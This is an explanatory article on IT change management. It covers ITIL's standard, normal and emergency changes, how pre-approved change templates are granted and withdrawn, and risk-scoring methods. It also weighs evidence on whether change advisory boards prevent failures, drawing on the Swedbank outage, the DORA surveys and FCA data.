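# Pre-approved standard changes and change advisory boards in IT change management

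## What are standard, normal and emergency changes?

In information technology, change management is the practice of controlling changes to computer systems already in use. Someone proposes a change, someone considers what could go wrong, and someone with authority approves or rejects it. The practice exists because working systems often fail just after someone changes them.

Most organizations that follow ITIL sort changes into three types. A standard change is low-risk and repeatable, and is approved in advance as a class, provided that staff follow a set procedure. A normal change is assessed, authorized and scheduled individually. An emergency change must happen as soon as possible, usually to end or prevent a serious incident, so it goes through a shortened process. Sorting changes this way lets a review committee spend less time on routine work, such as replacing a disk, and more on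 riskier changes, such as a database upgrade that could stop the payroll.

### What counts as a change, and what staff record about it

A production system is a live system that real users depend on, not one that engineers use for development or testing. A change means adding, modifying or removing anything that could affect a service. This definition closely follows AXELOS's *ITIL 4 Foundation Glossary* (2020), part of the ITIL guidance that supplies most of the field's vocabulary. The glossary includes both direct and indirect effects, so its definition, read literally, covers almost everything an IT department does.

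Organizations therefore limit which items fall under change control. EDUCAUSE's *IT Change Management* (2018), a guide for universities, advises weighing the benefit of controlling changes to an item against the effort, and the candidates include contracts and documentation as well as servers. Boston University's *Engineering IT Change Management* excludes printers, desktop installations and the systems that support development and testing. Under that policy, an engineer needs a change request to upgrade a production server but not a test server.

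The things inside the boundary are configuration items, which are components that staff have to manage to deliver a service. One item can contain others. *ITIL® glossary and abbreviations* (Hanna and Rance, 2011) gives the example of a server that is one configuration item and contains others for its processors, disks and memory. A configuration management database, or configuration database for short, records details of each item, such as its name, location and version number, and the relationships between items. The relationships make the database useful for judging a change. An engineer who wants to restart a database server can look up which applications depend on it, but will miss some if the records are out of date. Boston University closes a change record only after staff have made any updates the configuration database needs.

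A baseline is a reference point for later comparison. Hanna and Rance describe it as a snapshot, and add that an organization may take many snapshots but will use only some of them as baselines. AXELOS later broadened the term to any report or metric that serves as a starting point, which is too broad to be much help here. For controlling changes, the useful definition is a recorded state of a system that someone has reviewed and approved, against which engineers compare later states. If a change fails, the team can also use the baseline to attempt a rollback, which means returning the system to its state before the change.

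The last basic record is the change schedule, a calendar of planned and past changes. Teams check it to avoid working on the same system on the same night, and people investigating an outage usually check it to see what changed in the hour before the outage began.

### ITIL and its changing name for the practice

ITIL is guidance and has no legal force. Individuals can take exams in it, but no scheme certifies that an organization complies. This is partly why two organizations that claim to follow ITIL can handle the same request differently.

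ITIL began in the mid-1980s, when the British government's Central Computer and Telecommunications Agency started a project to collect good practice in IT, first as white papers and then as books, according to the University of Utah's *ITIL 4 history, guiding principles, and best practices*. IBM's *What is the IT Infrastructure Library (ITIL)?* dates the first edition to 1989, and change management was among the earliest titles, according to The Knowledge Academy's *History of ITIL*. Not all the ideas were new, as IBM had published the first volume of its own *A Management System for the Information Business* in 1980. New editions of ITIL came out in 2000, 2007 and 2019, with an update in 2011. AXELOS, a joint venture between the British government and the outsourcing company Capita, took over ownership in 2014, and the examination company PeopleCert bought AXELOS in 2021.

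For most of that time the practice was called "change management". ITIL 4, launched in February 2019, called it "change control", a name that lasted about eight months. Writing for AXELOS, Anand (2019) explained in *Continuous Integration/Continuous Deployment (Of Guidance)* that readers had taken the name to mean controlling changes or teams, when it was meant to refer to controlling the rate of changes. AXELOS considered going back to "change management" but chose "change enablement". Karu (2023), also writing for AXELOS, gives a broader reason in *ITIL 4 Practitioner Change Enablement*. Change management had gained a reputation for slowing things down, and the new name was meant to emphasize letting changes through within agreed limits.

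ITIL 4 changed the practice's name but kept the three types of change, as ITSM.tools' *Change Enablement in ITIL 4* notes. It also put more emphasis on automation and on spreading the power to approve changes. Many organizations and software vendors still call the practice "change management".

PeopleCert announced the current edition, ITIL (Version 5), in January 2026. In *Have questions about the new ITIL?*, PeopleCert says the 34 management practices "remain largely the same", with some adjustments to fit the new material. Change enablement is one of them, and PeopleCert teaches it in the same module as deployment, release, configuration and asset management. In *ITIL Foundation (Version 5), what's new?*, Jouravlev and Griffith, two of the company's ITIL architects, call the edition an evolution and say the serious shift is an eight-stage lifecycle for products and services. The new glossary's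 definition of change enablement, as reproduced in ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Management Practices Explained*, is identical to the 2020 wording.

ITIL Version 5 launched with the ITIL 4 versions of the detailed practice guides. According to Jouravlev's *ITIL (Version 5) Explained*, published by ITSM.tools, their revision was planned for the second half of 2026. The plan was to align terminology in all the guides and to add established uses of AI and more material on products to some. An unofficial study guide, ITIL v5 Compass' *Change Enablement*, lists the same three types of change under the new edition. PeopleCert plans to retire the ITIL 4 training modules on 31 December 2027, but its announcements don't suggest that organizations will have to reclassify their changes by then.

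### Three requests, from proposal to closure

*Change Enablement*, the guidance from Metro State, a university in Minnesota, lists six steps for a change. Staff record the request, assess it, get authorization, schedule the change, coordinate the work, and then review the result and close the record. Standard and emergency changes skip or reorder some of these steps. The types differ most in when someone authorizes the change.

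Take the renewal of a website's certificate, the file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the genuine site. Certificates expire, so the job comes round regularly and the steps hardly vary. At some earlier date the web team will have proposed certificate renewal as a standard change and written a change template, which sets out the procedure, the scope and the conditions. At Boston University the body that approves such a class is the change advisory board, or CAB, a group that assesses proposed changes. When a certificate is next due, an engineer picks the template from a catalogue and fills in the server and the time. In ServiceNow's *Change types* (2024), the documentation for a widely used system for tracking such requests, a standard change needs neither approval from colleagues nor authorization from the CAB. The engineer installs the certificate, checks that the site loads and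 closes the record. Metro State often handles such work as a service request, the same category as an ordinary request to the help desk. So the authorization came before this particular request existed, and on the day nobody but the engineer judges whether the job really fits the template. (What a class of change must show to earn that treatment is a question of its own.)

Upgrading the database behind a payroll system to a new major version is a typical normal change. The database team writes a request for change, which describes the proposed work and should include a plan for reversing it if it fails. ServiceNow's process then requires approval first from peers or a technical group, who can tell whether the plan would work, and then from change management and the CAB. Boston University sends a normal change to either its change manager or its CAB, depending on scope and risk. Either way,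 approval follows an assessment of the specific change and comes before any work starts.

The team then books a time. Normal changes usually go into a maintenance window, a period set aside for such work, or at least avoid a blackout window, when the organization wants no changes. A blackout window might cover the days around a payroll run. After the work is done, the upgrade gets a post-implementation review, which at Boston University means choosing one of six outcomes. The best outcome requires the team to have finished everything in the plan, stayed within the planned times and caused no incidents. The worst is a failed change whose rollback overran the window and caused incidents. Another outcome is for requests that their owners withdrew before starting.

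Suppose a software vendor releases a fix for a flaw that attackers are already using. ServiceNow and Metro State both give an urgent security patch as an example of an emergency change. In ServiceNow, the request skips peer and group review and goes straight to a CAB approval group, and the engineer installs the patch once that group approves it. Metro State also speeds up assessment and authorization, and leaves the documentation and full review until after the work.

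Boston University goes further and lets the owner of the service or of the affected component approve an emergency change "directly or implicitly", and staff can write the record afterwards. The university also has a fourth type, the urgent change, for work that must happen sooner than the prescribed notice period allows. The change manager or an emergency group must approve urgent changes. "Emergency change" can therefore mean quick approval beforehand in one organisation and approval after the fact in another.

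### Who may say yes

A change authority is whoever can authorize a given kind of change. AXELOS defines it as a person or group. ITSM.tools extends the idea to peer review, delegated teams, people from the business side for high-risk changes, and automated approval, in which software tests new code and releases it if the tests pass. Responsibility for an automated approval presumably rests with whoever decided that passing those tests was enough.

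The CAB is the best-known body in this area. Its members usually come from several technical teams and from the parts of the business that depend on the systems, sometimes with outside suppliers. It often meets weekly, but urgent changes can't always wait for the next meeting. Many organizations therefore have an emergency CAB, or ECAB, made up of a few people from the full board who can confer at short notice. Boston University sends some of its urgent changes to its ECAB.

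Sources differ on whether a change advisory board (CAB) should only advise on changes or also approve them. Karu complains that the board "was often sadly and wrongly morphed into a Change Approval Board". At Metro State, the CAB may offer expert advice on high-impact changes, but a designated change authority decides. ServiceNow, however, includes CAB authorization in the normal change process, and Boston University's CAB approves whole classes of standard change and some individual normal changes.

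Whether the board advises or approves makes a practical difference. If it advises, one identifiable person or team decides, can go ahead against the advice, and answers for the result. If it approves, the change waits for the meeting and the board's members share the responsibility. ITIL itself has moved away from the board. EasyVista's *The Change Enablement Practice* says that the CAB is now hard to find in the ITIL 4 guidance. EasyVista sells software in this market, so the remark might deserve some caution, but the AXELOS glossary supports it, with an entry for "change authority" and none for "change advisory board". Whether review by such boards prevents failures is a separate, empirical question.

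### Sorting five changes

Organizations differ, but a typical sorting of some common jobs would look something like this.

| Change | Usual type | What could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a failed disk in storage that keeps a second copy of the data | Standard | Normal if there is no second copy; emergency if the service is already down |
| Renew a website's certificate | Standard | Emergency if the old one has expired and users cannot get in |
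| Add a firewall rule, which lets some network traffic through | Normal | Standard if it follows a narrow, familiar pattern between two internal servers |
| Upgrade a database to a new major version | Normal | Emergency if a fault in the old version is corrupting data |
| Patch a flaw that attackers are using | Emergency | Standard or normal if nobody is attacking and the patch can join the monthly round |

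A change's type depends on the system and the circumstances as much as on the action. For example, Boston University assesses the risk of a change with four yes-or-no questions. Will the change interrupt or degrade the service? Does it take two or more teams? Is there a single point of failure, meaning a component whose loss would stop everything? Is the activity new, or a high-risk routine? The risk is low if every answer is no, moderate with one or two yes answers, high with three and very high with four.

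The risk of replacing a disk depends on the system, even when the part and tools are the same. In a storage array that keeps a second copy of everything and allows a swap while it is running, a technician who does the job every month can answer no to all four questions, and the risk is low. In an old server with a single disk, the swap stops the service and the disk is a single point of failure, so two answers are yes. If another team also has to restore the data from backup, three answers are yes and the risk is high.

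The method is crude, and probably has to be if busy people are going to use it. It counts answers without weighting them, so a few seconds of slowness scores the same as a day without service. The score also leaves out the number of people affected. Boston University records that separately, on a scale from five or fewer users up to the whole College of Engineering, and uses both the score and the scale to choose the approver. None of the four questions covers other recent changes to the same system.

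Three types are rather few for the variety of work involved, and many organizations define finer categories within them. ITIL uses the term "change model" for a repeatable way of handling one particular kind of change. An older ITIL definition, archived by the European physics laboratory CERN, gives examples ranging from a password reset, which may need no approval, to a major software release, which has many steps that need it. A standard change is one whose model already includes the approval.

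Somebody has to decide which category a request belongs in, and that person often wants the work done. American defence engineers faced this problem long before ITIL. Their configuration control boards ruled on changes to the approved design of a weapon or vehicle, and the rules divided changes by who had to approve them. A Class I change affected something the government had specified, such as performance, an interface or the cost, and needed the government's approval. The contractor could approve a Class II change, such as a correction to a drawing, on its own. The government's representative usually still checked a Class II change, but only to confirm that the contractor had classified it correctly.

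## How does a routine change earn advance approval, and how does it lose it?

In the defence contractors' system, someone usually checked the classification of each small change. With standard changes, the main check happens once, when an organization approves a class of change. A lot therefore depends on what the team had to show before that approval and what would prompt another review.

### From a first success to a catalogue entry

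A standard change usually starts out as a normal change, which a team must submit for approval each time it does the work. Universities differ on how many times the work must go well before the team can ask for advance approval. The University of Texas at Austin's *Change Management FAQ* requires success in "the most recent three consecutive instances". Stanford wants the change to have gone through the normal process "at least 3-5 times with no issues". The University of North Dakota's *IT Change Management Practice* asks for work "executed successfully many times" without giving a number.

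Others accept a single success. Vanderbilt University IT's *Change Management Process* (2021) has the owner nominate one existing successful change. In *Request a "Change" Become a "Standard Change"*, Miami University also asks for one, plus documents showing that the work is repeatable and reasons for thinking it low-risk. EGI, a federation of computing centres for European research, will consider a change with one past success if staff expect it to recur. Virginia Tech's *Operational Change Management Standard* sets no number of past successes and instead advises staff to test the procedure as thoroughly as feasible.

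These counts depend on how an organization defines success. The University of Texas at Austin treats a change as unsuccessful if staff had to back it out, left it incomplete or overran the maintenance window. UCF IT (2016), the central IT department at the University of Central Florida, is stricter. It rates a change that achieves all its goals but departs from the documented plan as only "successful with issues", so three clean runs under its definition are stronger evidence for advance approval than three under a looser one.

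The team next writes a proposal. The form in Stanford's *Completing Standard Change Template Proposal* has two parts. In the first, the team argues for advance approval, using sample changes as evidence, and the second contains the template. The team then takes the proposal to the CAB. At the University of Texas at Austin, the submitter can't edit a proposal after sending it in, though a CAB approver can.

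The board isn't always involved in advance approval. By default, ServiceNow's software sends approval requests to members of the change management group, according to *Propose a standard change template*. At Virginia Tech, the owner of the affected system can approve a low-risk procedure alone, and only moderate-risk ones should go to the CAB. The US Internal Revenue Service's *Change Management Policy* (2026), however, requires whoever authorizes a change to be independent of whoever carries it out. For a standard change, that presumably means the engineers who run the procedure shouldn't approve it in advance.

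An approved template goes into a catalogue. ServiceNow's *Standard change catalog* describes software that groups templates by category, controls which users can reach them, and copies the approved details into each new request. EGI keeps a list for each service, and every entry links to the request that the board first reviewed, so an engineer can compare the current job with it.

### What a template has to fix

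Advance approval is of little use unless the next job resembles the ones reviewers examined. Virginia Tech allows little variation between uses of a procedure "apart from changes in parameters", the details staff fill in each time. For example, a web team renewing certificates runs the same commands each time but changes the server's name. But most of a change's risk can depend on a parameter. If a firewall template accepts any network address, an engineer could use it to admit one office printer or the whole internet. So the template needs to limit the values staff can enter as well as list the parameters.

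It also has to specify which systems the procedure covers and who may use it. Stanford restricts each template to one group of staff, and Virginia Tech expects a record of the roles or people authorized. The policies mostly exclude systems by effect rather than by name. For example, North Dakota's standard changes must have no customer impact, and Virginia Tech excludes anything it rates as high-risk. The engineer therefore has to judge whether a particular server qualifies, unless the template lists the servers.

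A pre-approved change must also meet certain conditions before work starts. Jackson's *Change Management Process*, the 2018 rules for Wright State University, lets staff skip further approval only if they follow the approved proposal and stay within approved maintenance windows. Other preconditions depend on the job. For example, a technician replacing a disk should confirm that the second copy of the data is healthy before removing the disk.

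Finally, the engineer needs to know how to check the result and when to abandon the change. Brigham Young University's *Change Management* requires both in normal and emergency requests. Its model answer, to revert to the backup if error rates exceed 5% in 10 minutes, would work equally well in a template. A threshold like that spares the engineer from having to decide during the change how many errors justify reverting. If the work departs from the plan, UCF IT requires staff to stop immediately and notify the change manager, who can order a rollback, allow the departure or consult the emergency board.

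For the certificate renewal, a template that did all this might cover 40 departmental web servers on a named list and exclude the university's sign-on page. The new certificate must come from the usual issuer and cover the same web addresses. Before starting, the engineer saves a copy of the old certificate and confirms that nobody else is working on the server. Afterwards, the engineer loads the site from outside the university network and checks the new expiry date. If the site isn't working within five minutes, the engineer restores the old certificate and reports an incident.

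Stanford's form is looser than this because it lets staff alter the change plan each time they use the template, although it locks the description and the risk assessment. Staff probably need some freedom to fill in details, but the plan also contains the steps. An engineer could rewrite those steps, and the request would still carry the risk rating the board gave the old ones. It would be safer to lock the steps and leave blanks for the details.

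### Using the approval, and losing it

Advance approval makes routine changes faster. Teams at the University of Texas at Austin must publish the maintenance window for a normal change five business days ahead, while a standard change needs no notice. Virginia Tech requires no review afterwards if the work succeeds, but it does require a separate record each time the change is made.

Without those records, nobody can tell whether a procedure has started to fail more often. UCF IT calculates a change success rate by dividing the number of successful changes by the number submitted, excluding those cancelled before work began. But its policy, as revised in 2018, excludes standard changes from the process for the time being. The University of Texas at Austin exempts automated changes that meet the standard criteria. Exemptions like these could leave the most frequent changes out of the figures.

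Vanderbilt has the clearest rule for failures. After even one, the engineer backs the change out if necessary and holds a post-implementation review, and the CAB then considers whether the procedure should remain standard. UCF IT seems to wait for a pattern, since its policy lets the board turn a standard change into a normal one if it is "a routine failure". Virginia Tech requires a review after any bad outcome, which should cover the root cause and possible revisions, but its rules don't suspend the procedure in the meantime. North Dakota can also bar staff from making any changes if they go beyond the approved scope.

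Approval can also lapse with time, though often it doesn't. Vanderbilt reviews its active templates every year. EGI says "regularly" and Virginia Tech "periodically", neither of which sets a deadline. In a 2022 post on ServiceNow's user forum, *Do Standard Change templates have a valid to date OOB?*, someone whose organization was considering a 12-month limit reported that the software didn't appear to have one built in. In another forum thread, *Standard change review*, users mention yearly and quarterly reviews, and one recommends sending any template with a failure in the past six months back to the CAB. These few posts can't show how common such practices are.

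ServiceNow's *Modify or retire a standard change template* requires a user to enter a business justification to retire a template, after which nobody can create new requests from it. But if a template has no expiry date, keeping it needs no justification, so a procedure written for a server that the organization has since rebuilt can stay in the catalogue because nobody got round to removing it. Modified templates are less of a problem because each approved modification creates a new version.

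### How one answer can change the type

Risk is usually understood as likelihood times impact. A change with a 1 in 50 chance of cutting off 100 people for an hour has an expected loss of two person-hours. IT departments seldom know such figures, so they use questionnaires and grids to assess risk.

The University of North Texas System's *Change Enablement* standard (2025) uses a grid to rate a change's risk by its impact and its likelihood of success, which depends on past experience and testing. For example, a change might involve a critical service with more than 50 users, where a failure would break the agreed limits on downtime. The risk is high if the team has never made the change successfully and hasn't tested it, moderate if it has worked before after some trouble and has had basic tests, and low if it has worked before and passed full testing. The damage from a failure would be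 the same in all three cases. A change that could affect most users is always rated at least moderate. The grid doesn't specify how many past successes a team needs.

Questionnaires differ mainly in how they combine the answers. Vanderbilt asks four questions, scores each answer 1, 2 or 4, and adds the scores. Four answers of 1 total 4, which is low risk and has a recommended lead time of one business day. Changing one answer to 2 raises the total to 5, which is medium risk, and the lead time to seven business days. Virginia Tech asks six questions and takes the highest answer as the overall risk. A high-risk procedure can't be routine (its word for standard), so one high-risk answer makes it a normal change. For example, a certificate renewal that might qualify as routine on a departmental website might not on the university's sign-on page, where a failure could directly affect teaching.

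The choice of method can matter more than the change itself, for example when a change is mild in every other way but staff can neither test it outside the production system nor back it out.

| Organization | Method | Result for this change |
|---|---|---|
| Wright State (Jackson) | Adds four scores from 1 to 4, where 4 is safest | 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13, low risk |
| Boston University | Counts "yes" answers to four questions, none about testing or rollback | 0, low risk |
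| Vanderbilt University IT | Adds four scores of 1, 2 or 4, where 1 is safest | 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7, medium risk |
| Virginia Tech | Takes the highest of six scores from 1 to 3 | 3, high risk |

If the questionnaire scores are added together, several low-risk answers can offset a high-risk one. Using the highest score prevents this, but it sends more changes to review. The second method seems better for advance approval because nobody will assess the individual change later. Vanderbilt avoids the problem by not using the questionnaire to decide which changes are standard. According to its process document, "low risk" has only its general meaning in that context.

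Virginia Tech's questionnaire has a different weakness. Two of its six questions concern timing, including whether the work overlaps with other scheduled changes. A procedure has no date when its owner seeks approval, so the owner can only answer for typical conditions. Virginia Tech requires no new risk assessment when an engineer later uses the procedure, so nobody has to check for overlap once the date is known. Limiting the combined effect of many changes requires separate rules.

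### What a run of successes proves

Past success counts for a lot in these policies, so it is worth working out how much it shows. Suppose a procedure has a fixed chance *p* of failing each time. The chance that it succeeds *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

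This is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. For large *n*, it is close to 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

| Successes, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The 63% figure is an upper bound. Three successes alone can't rule out a failure rate that high, but they don't mean the procedure probably fails most of the time. A procedure that fails one time in five has a 51% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 successes, or about 25 years for a monthly job.

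Counting only the most recent runs weakens the evidence further. Under the University of Texas at Austin's rule, a team whose change fails can keep trying until it succeeds three times in a row. A procedure that fails one time in five would do that in fewer than five attempts on average, and one that fails half the time would take 14. Vanderbilt and EGI start from a change that somebody picked because it succeeded, so its success provides almost no statistical evidence that the procedure is reliable.

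Even the figures in the table depend on generous assumptions. The first is that staff followed the same procedure every time, which is doubtful where they can edit the plan. The second is that conditions stayed the same, but production systems change constantly, which Virginia Tech gives as a reason to reassess old procedures. The third is that the trials were independent. If an engineer patches 30 identical servers in one night, a flaw in the patch would probably show up on all of them or none, so the result is closer to one trial than to 30. A bad change can also go unnoticed for weeks and be recorded as a success. Trust in a run of successes played a part in the large outages at two telephone companies, Rogers in Canada and Optus in Australia.

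Engineers don't judge a change only by counting its successful runs. The web team knows that certificate renewal works by replacing a file the server reads with a newer one of the same kind. Tests on spare machines and experience with similar jobs supply further evidence. Suppose this knowledge justifies an estimate of a 2% failure rate, held about as firmly as if the team had seen one failure in 50 earlier runs. Three more successes would lower the estimate to one in 53, or 1.9%, so nearly all the team's confidence comes from what it already knew.

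If so, a rule requiring three successes establishes only that the written procedure works at all and that someone has followed it more than once. The case for low risk has to come from an explanation of why the procedure is safe, so Miami's form, which requires only one success but also requires that explanation, may be more sensible.

The engineer's other defence is that rollback keeps failures short. A change that fails one time in ten and takes five minutes to reverse causes half a minute of downtime on average. A change that fails one time in a thousand but takes the service down for two days causes almost three minutes on average, even though it fails far less often. On this reasoning, easy rollback should count for more than a long record, and Wright State's low rating for a change that nobody can back out looks like a mistake.

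Staff mostly run a rollback when something has gone wrong. If a procedure has succeeded 30 times out of 30, they may never have needed its rollback, and the record provides no evidence that the rollback works. The IRS requires rollback or recovery capabilities to be "validated". To meet that requirement for a procedure that has never failed, a team would have to back out a working change on purpose, preferably on a test system.

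## Does review by a change advisory board prevent failures?

In many organizations, a change advisory board (CAB) must review any change that has no advance approval. Nobody has yet shown that these boards prevent many failures. In surveys of software teams, approval by people outside the team is associated with slower delivery and no clear reduction in failed changes. But the strongest results come from organizations that send every production change to a board or a manager. There is much less evidence on boards that review only the riskiest changes, which is the purpose of sorting changes into types.

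### What supporters expect from a board

*The New Change Management*, a post by the market research company Forrester, lists coordination, lower risk and an audit trail as three legitimate aims of the change process. Coordination is probably the easiest to defend. Suppose the payroll team plans to upgrade its database on Thursday night, while the network team plans to replace the switch that connects the database to its backups. A careful colleague could approve either plan without knowing about the other. A board that includes both teams might notice that the payroll team would have no backup to restore if the upgrade failed.

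A board can also bring in people who know the business. An engineer can judge whether the upgrade is likely to work, but may not know that the payroll staff have moved their year-end run to the next morning.

Separation of duties is the rule that nobody should control a change from start to finish, so someone other than its author has to approve it. The rule guards against fraud as well as mistakes, since an engineer who could write and release payment software alone could redirect money. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), a survey report from a research group at Google Cloud, cites the payment card industry's security standard and a risk framework for US federal agencies as examples of frameworks that require separation of duties. Auditors typically want evidence that someone authorized each change, and a board's records provide it.

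Supporters can also point to IT Process Institute studies and *The Visible Ops Handbook*, which in the 2000s linked disciplined change management to better operations. Gene Kim, who co-wrote the handbook and later co-wrote one of the best-known attacks on external approval, began studying high-performing IT organizations in 1999, according to *The Science Behind the 2013 Puppet Labs DevOps Survey Of Practice* (2013), a blog post by one of his fellow researchers. Studying high performers can reveal habits they share, but it can't establish that those habits made them successful. An organization can also be disciplined about recording, testing and authorizing changes without holding a weekly advisory board meeting.

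Forrester found that effective change management had some of the strongest correlations with high availability. This supports having a process, though perhaps less strongly than it seems to. If respondents rated their own process, those with few outages would probably have called it effective whatever it contained.

### The review that Swedbank skipped

On 28 April 2022, Swedbank, Sweden's largest banking group by number of customers, changed one of its most important systems without consulting its board. The bank was preparing to report information required under new EU sanctions, and the deadline was still about four weeks away, on 27 May. Someone set the system's parameters wrongly. According to *Remark and administrative fine* (2023), the decision on the case by Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, the error stopped about 1.7 million deposit transactions and left almost 960,000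 customers with incorrect balances. About 160,000 couldn't make payments, at the time of month when most Swedes receive their salaries and pay their bills.

Swedbank's rules required board review because the work fell outside the bank's normal window for changes. The board should have considered what would happen if the change failed and whether the date clashed with salary payments. Staff also went ahead without a formal request, a risk assessment or a recovery plan. They didn't tell the supplier that had built the system, even though the supplier had earlier expressed at least uncertainty about the idea.

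A board would probably not have spotted the wrong parameter, because its members review a plan rather than watch an engineer type. A test or a second engineer would have been more likely to catch it. But the board could have moved the date, asked for a recovery plan and required a call to the supplier. A recovery plan might have helped a great deal, since correcting the original error delayed another 2.1 million payments. The incident also doubled some customers' cash deposits, so they could spend money they didn't have. Swedbank told Finansinspektionen that skipping the process had most likely slowed its analysis and increased the damage.

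Finansinspektionen fined Swedbank SEK 850 million, about 12% of the maximum. The bank argued that its procedures were adequate and normally worked well. The regulator replied that good procedures aren't enough if a bank has no suitable way to make sure staff follow them. The fine was for enforcing its procedures poorly, so the regulator didn't need to decide whether change advisory boards prevent failures.

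High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* draws the opposite lesson from the same decision. One case is too little evidence for either lesson, because an outage after a skipped review doesn't show how often reviewed changes fail. Swedbank responded by starting to build a check into the system so that staff could not bypass the process again.

### What the DORA surveys found

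Most of the case against boards comes from a series of surveys about DevOps, an approach in which developers work closely with the staff who run live systems, usually using a lot of automation. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) drew on more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organizations between 2014 and 2017. The researchers used snowball sampling, sending invitations through mailing lists and social media and asking readers to pass them on. Forsgren and Humble later continued the work at DORA.

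The surveys measure four things. Deployment frequency is how often a team releases software. Lead time is how long new code takes to start running in production after a developer commits it. Restore time is how long the team takes to repair a service after an incident, and the change fail rate is the share of changes that degrade the service and need a repair.

Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, based on more than 9,200 responses, found that external approval greatly slowed delivery, did almost nothing to reduce failed changes, and had no effect on restore times. Peer review, in which members of the technical team check each other's work, was associated with better performance.

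*Accelerate* distinguished four ways of approving changes. *Management Practices for Software*, a reader's notes on the relevant chapter, gives these results:

| Who approves production changes | Link with delivery performance |
|---|---|
| An outside manager or board approves all of them | Lower |
| Only high-risk changes need approval | No significant link |
| Colleagues review each other's changes | Higher |
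| Nobody, as there is no approval process | Higher |

In a book passage reproduced in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, Forsgren and colleagues reported that external approval was correlated with worse lead times, deployment frequency and restore times, but not with the change fail rate. They called external approval "worse than having no change approval process at all".

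That verdict fits the first row of the table better than the second. An organization that approves routine work in advance and reviews only the risky remainder is closer to the second row, where the researchers found no significant link. Elsewhere in the book, Forsgren and colleagues report that having a board at all did not predict performance. The organizations in the last row, which have no approval process, may be small or may run systems where a mistake does little harm, and a bank would not become like them by abolishing its process.

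The 2019 survey had almost 1,000 respondents. DORA called a process heavyweight if an outside party, such as a CAB or a senior manager, had to approve significant changes. Respondents with such a process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, a group that did badly on all four measures. Respondents who clearly understood their organization's process and were confident of getting a change through it promptly were 1.8 times more likely to be in the elite group.

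Only 12% of the sample were low performers. DORA doesn't say how many respondents had a heavyweight process. If half did, and 2.6 is a ratio of probabilities, then about 17% of that half would be low performers, compared with 7% of the other half. That is a substantial difference, but about five in six respondents with a heavyweight process would still not be low performers.

DORA also tested whether more formal approval was associated with a lower change fail rate and found no evidence that it was. It proposed that approval might raise the rate by delaying changes. If a board meets weekly, a change that becomes ready at a random time waits three and a half days on average. The team keeps working in the meantime, so its next release is larger and harder to diagnose if something breaks. DORA reports that the data supported this explanation but does not give the size of the effect.

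Forrester also found that sending every change to a board, whatever its risk, had no correlation with availability, business results or the change failure rate. The post describing this research gives no sample size or coefficients, so it is hard to say how large an effect the study could have missed.

### How far to trust the null result

The evidence that boards don't reduce failures is weaker than the evidence that they slow delivery. One reason is that DORA's 2019 survey recorded failure rates in six broad bands, the lowest of which was 0–15%. The typical elite, high and medium performers all fell into that band, while the typical low performer reported 46–60%.

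DORA's bands are far too wide to show whether a board reduces failures at a bank. In a review of British financial firms, 1.6% of all changes and 3.8% of major changes led to an incident. The review's definitions differ slightly from DORA's, but firms like these would fall in DORA's lowest band with or without a board. The survey therefore could not detect the effect of a board that halved the failure rate from 4% to 2%.

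The 2014 result has a similar problem. Puppet Labs found that the change fail rate didn't correlate strongly with any specific practice, including automated testing, so the result is no more a reason to abolish boards than to abolish tests. More likely, respondents don't know their failure rates very precisely.

The 2019 report also says that earlier research found heavyweight approval "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which literally means that more approval went with fewer failures. This is probably a mistake, because the 2014 report that it cites found a negligible effect.

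These surveys are all cross-sectional, meaning that they compare organizations at one point in time, so they can't show whether boards cause poor performance or are a response to it. DORA warns that organizations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals, which could also explain the 2.6 figure. If troubled organizations set up boards, then boards will be associated with poor performance even if every one of them does some good.

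Other differences between organizations could produce the same pattern. DORA found that companies with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and suggested heavyweight processes and tightly connected systems as likely reasons. Old, tightly connected systems are slow to change and easy to break, and they also make managers want a board. In DORA's statistical model, the link between change approval and delivery performance was significant only at the 5% level, while most other links were significant at the 0.1% level.

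DORA acknowledges that its sample probably leaves out organizations unfamiliar with DevOps. Martin Fowler, a software engineer who wrote a foreword to *Accelerate*, recommends the book but notes that it relies on surveys of subjective perceptions and that its conclusions match much of what he already advocated. He wanted other teams to confirm the results using different methods.

None of this justifies sending every change to a board. An extra approval almost by definition adds delay, and nobody in this literature has found a benefit to weigh against the delay. It seems reasonable to ask those who want the extra approval to show how it helps.

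### A million changes at British financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in the UK, has published figures that came largely from firms' own records of changes and incidents, which is closer to what Fowler had asked for. It collected operational figures for 2019 from 23 banks, insurers and other firms, and examined the full change and incident logs of four more. According to *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), the firms made over one million production changes, an average of about 35,000 each.

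Most of the million changes went well. The FCA counts 13,767 resulting incidents, 14% of which affected customers, but its appendix gives nearly 20,000 without explaining the difference. These counts imply a failure rate of between 1.4% and 2%, consistent with the FCA's own figure of 1.6%. Failed changes did a disproportionate amount of damage, causing 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents but 24% of those that firms rated as high severity.

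Firms made nearly 68,000 major changes, which led to 2,600 incidents. These changes generally received more scrutiny than others and failed more than twice as often. Firms sent the boards the changes that were most likely to fail, so the higher failure rate isn't evidence against the boards.

Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and in some firms the board didn't reject a single change all year. The FCA said this raised questions about boards as a form of assurance, and suggested that many might be playing more of a "flight control" role. The law firm Osborne Clarke described a tendency towards rubber-stamping.

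But a good board would also have a high approval rate if most proposals were good. Suppose two boards each review 1,000 major changes and reject 50. At each firm, 36 of the 950 approved changes fail, which matches the FCA's 3.8%.

| | Board that recognizes flaws | Board that rejects at random |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that would have failed | 86 | 38 |
| Flawed proposals among the 50 rejected | 50 | 2 |
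| Approved changes that fail | 36 | 36 |
| Share of failures prevented | 58% | 5% |

Two boards could have the same 95% approval rate and the same failure rate, even if one prevents more than half of all failures and the other prevents almost none. Telling them apart would require knowing what would have happened if the rejected changes had been made.

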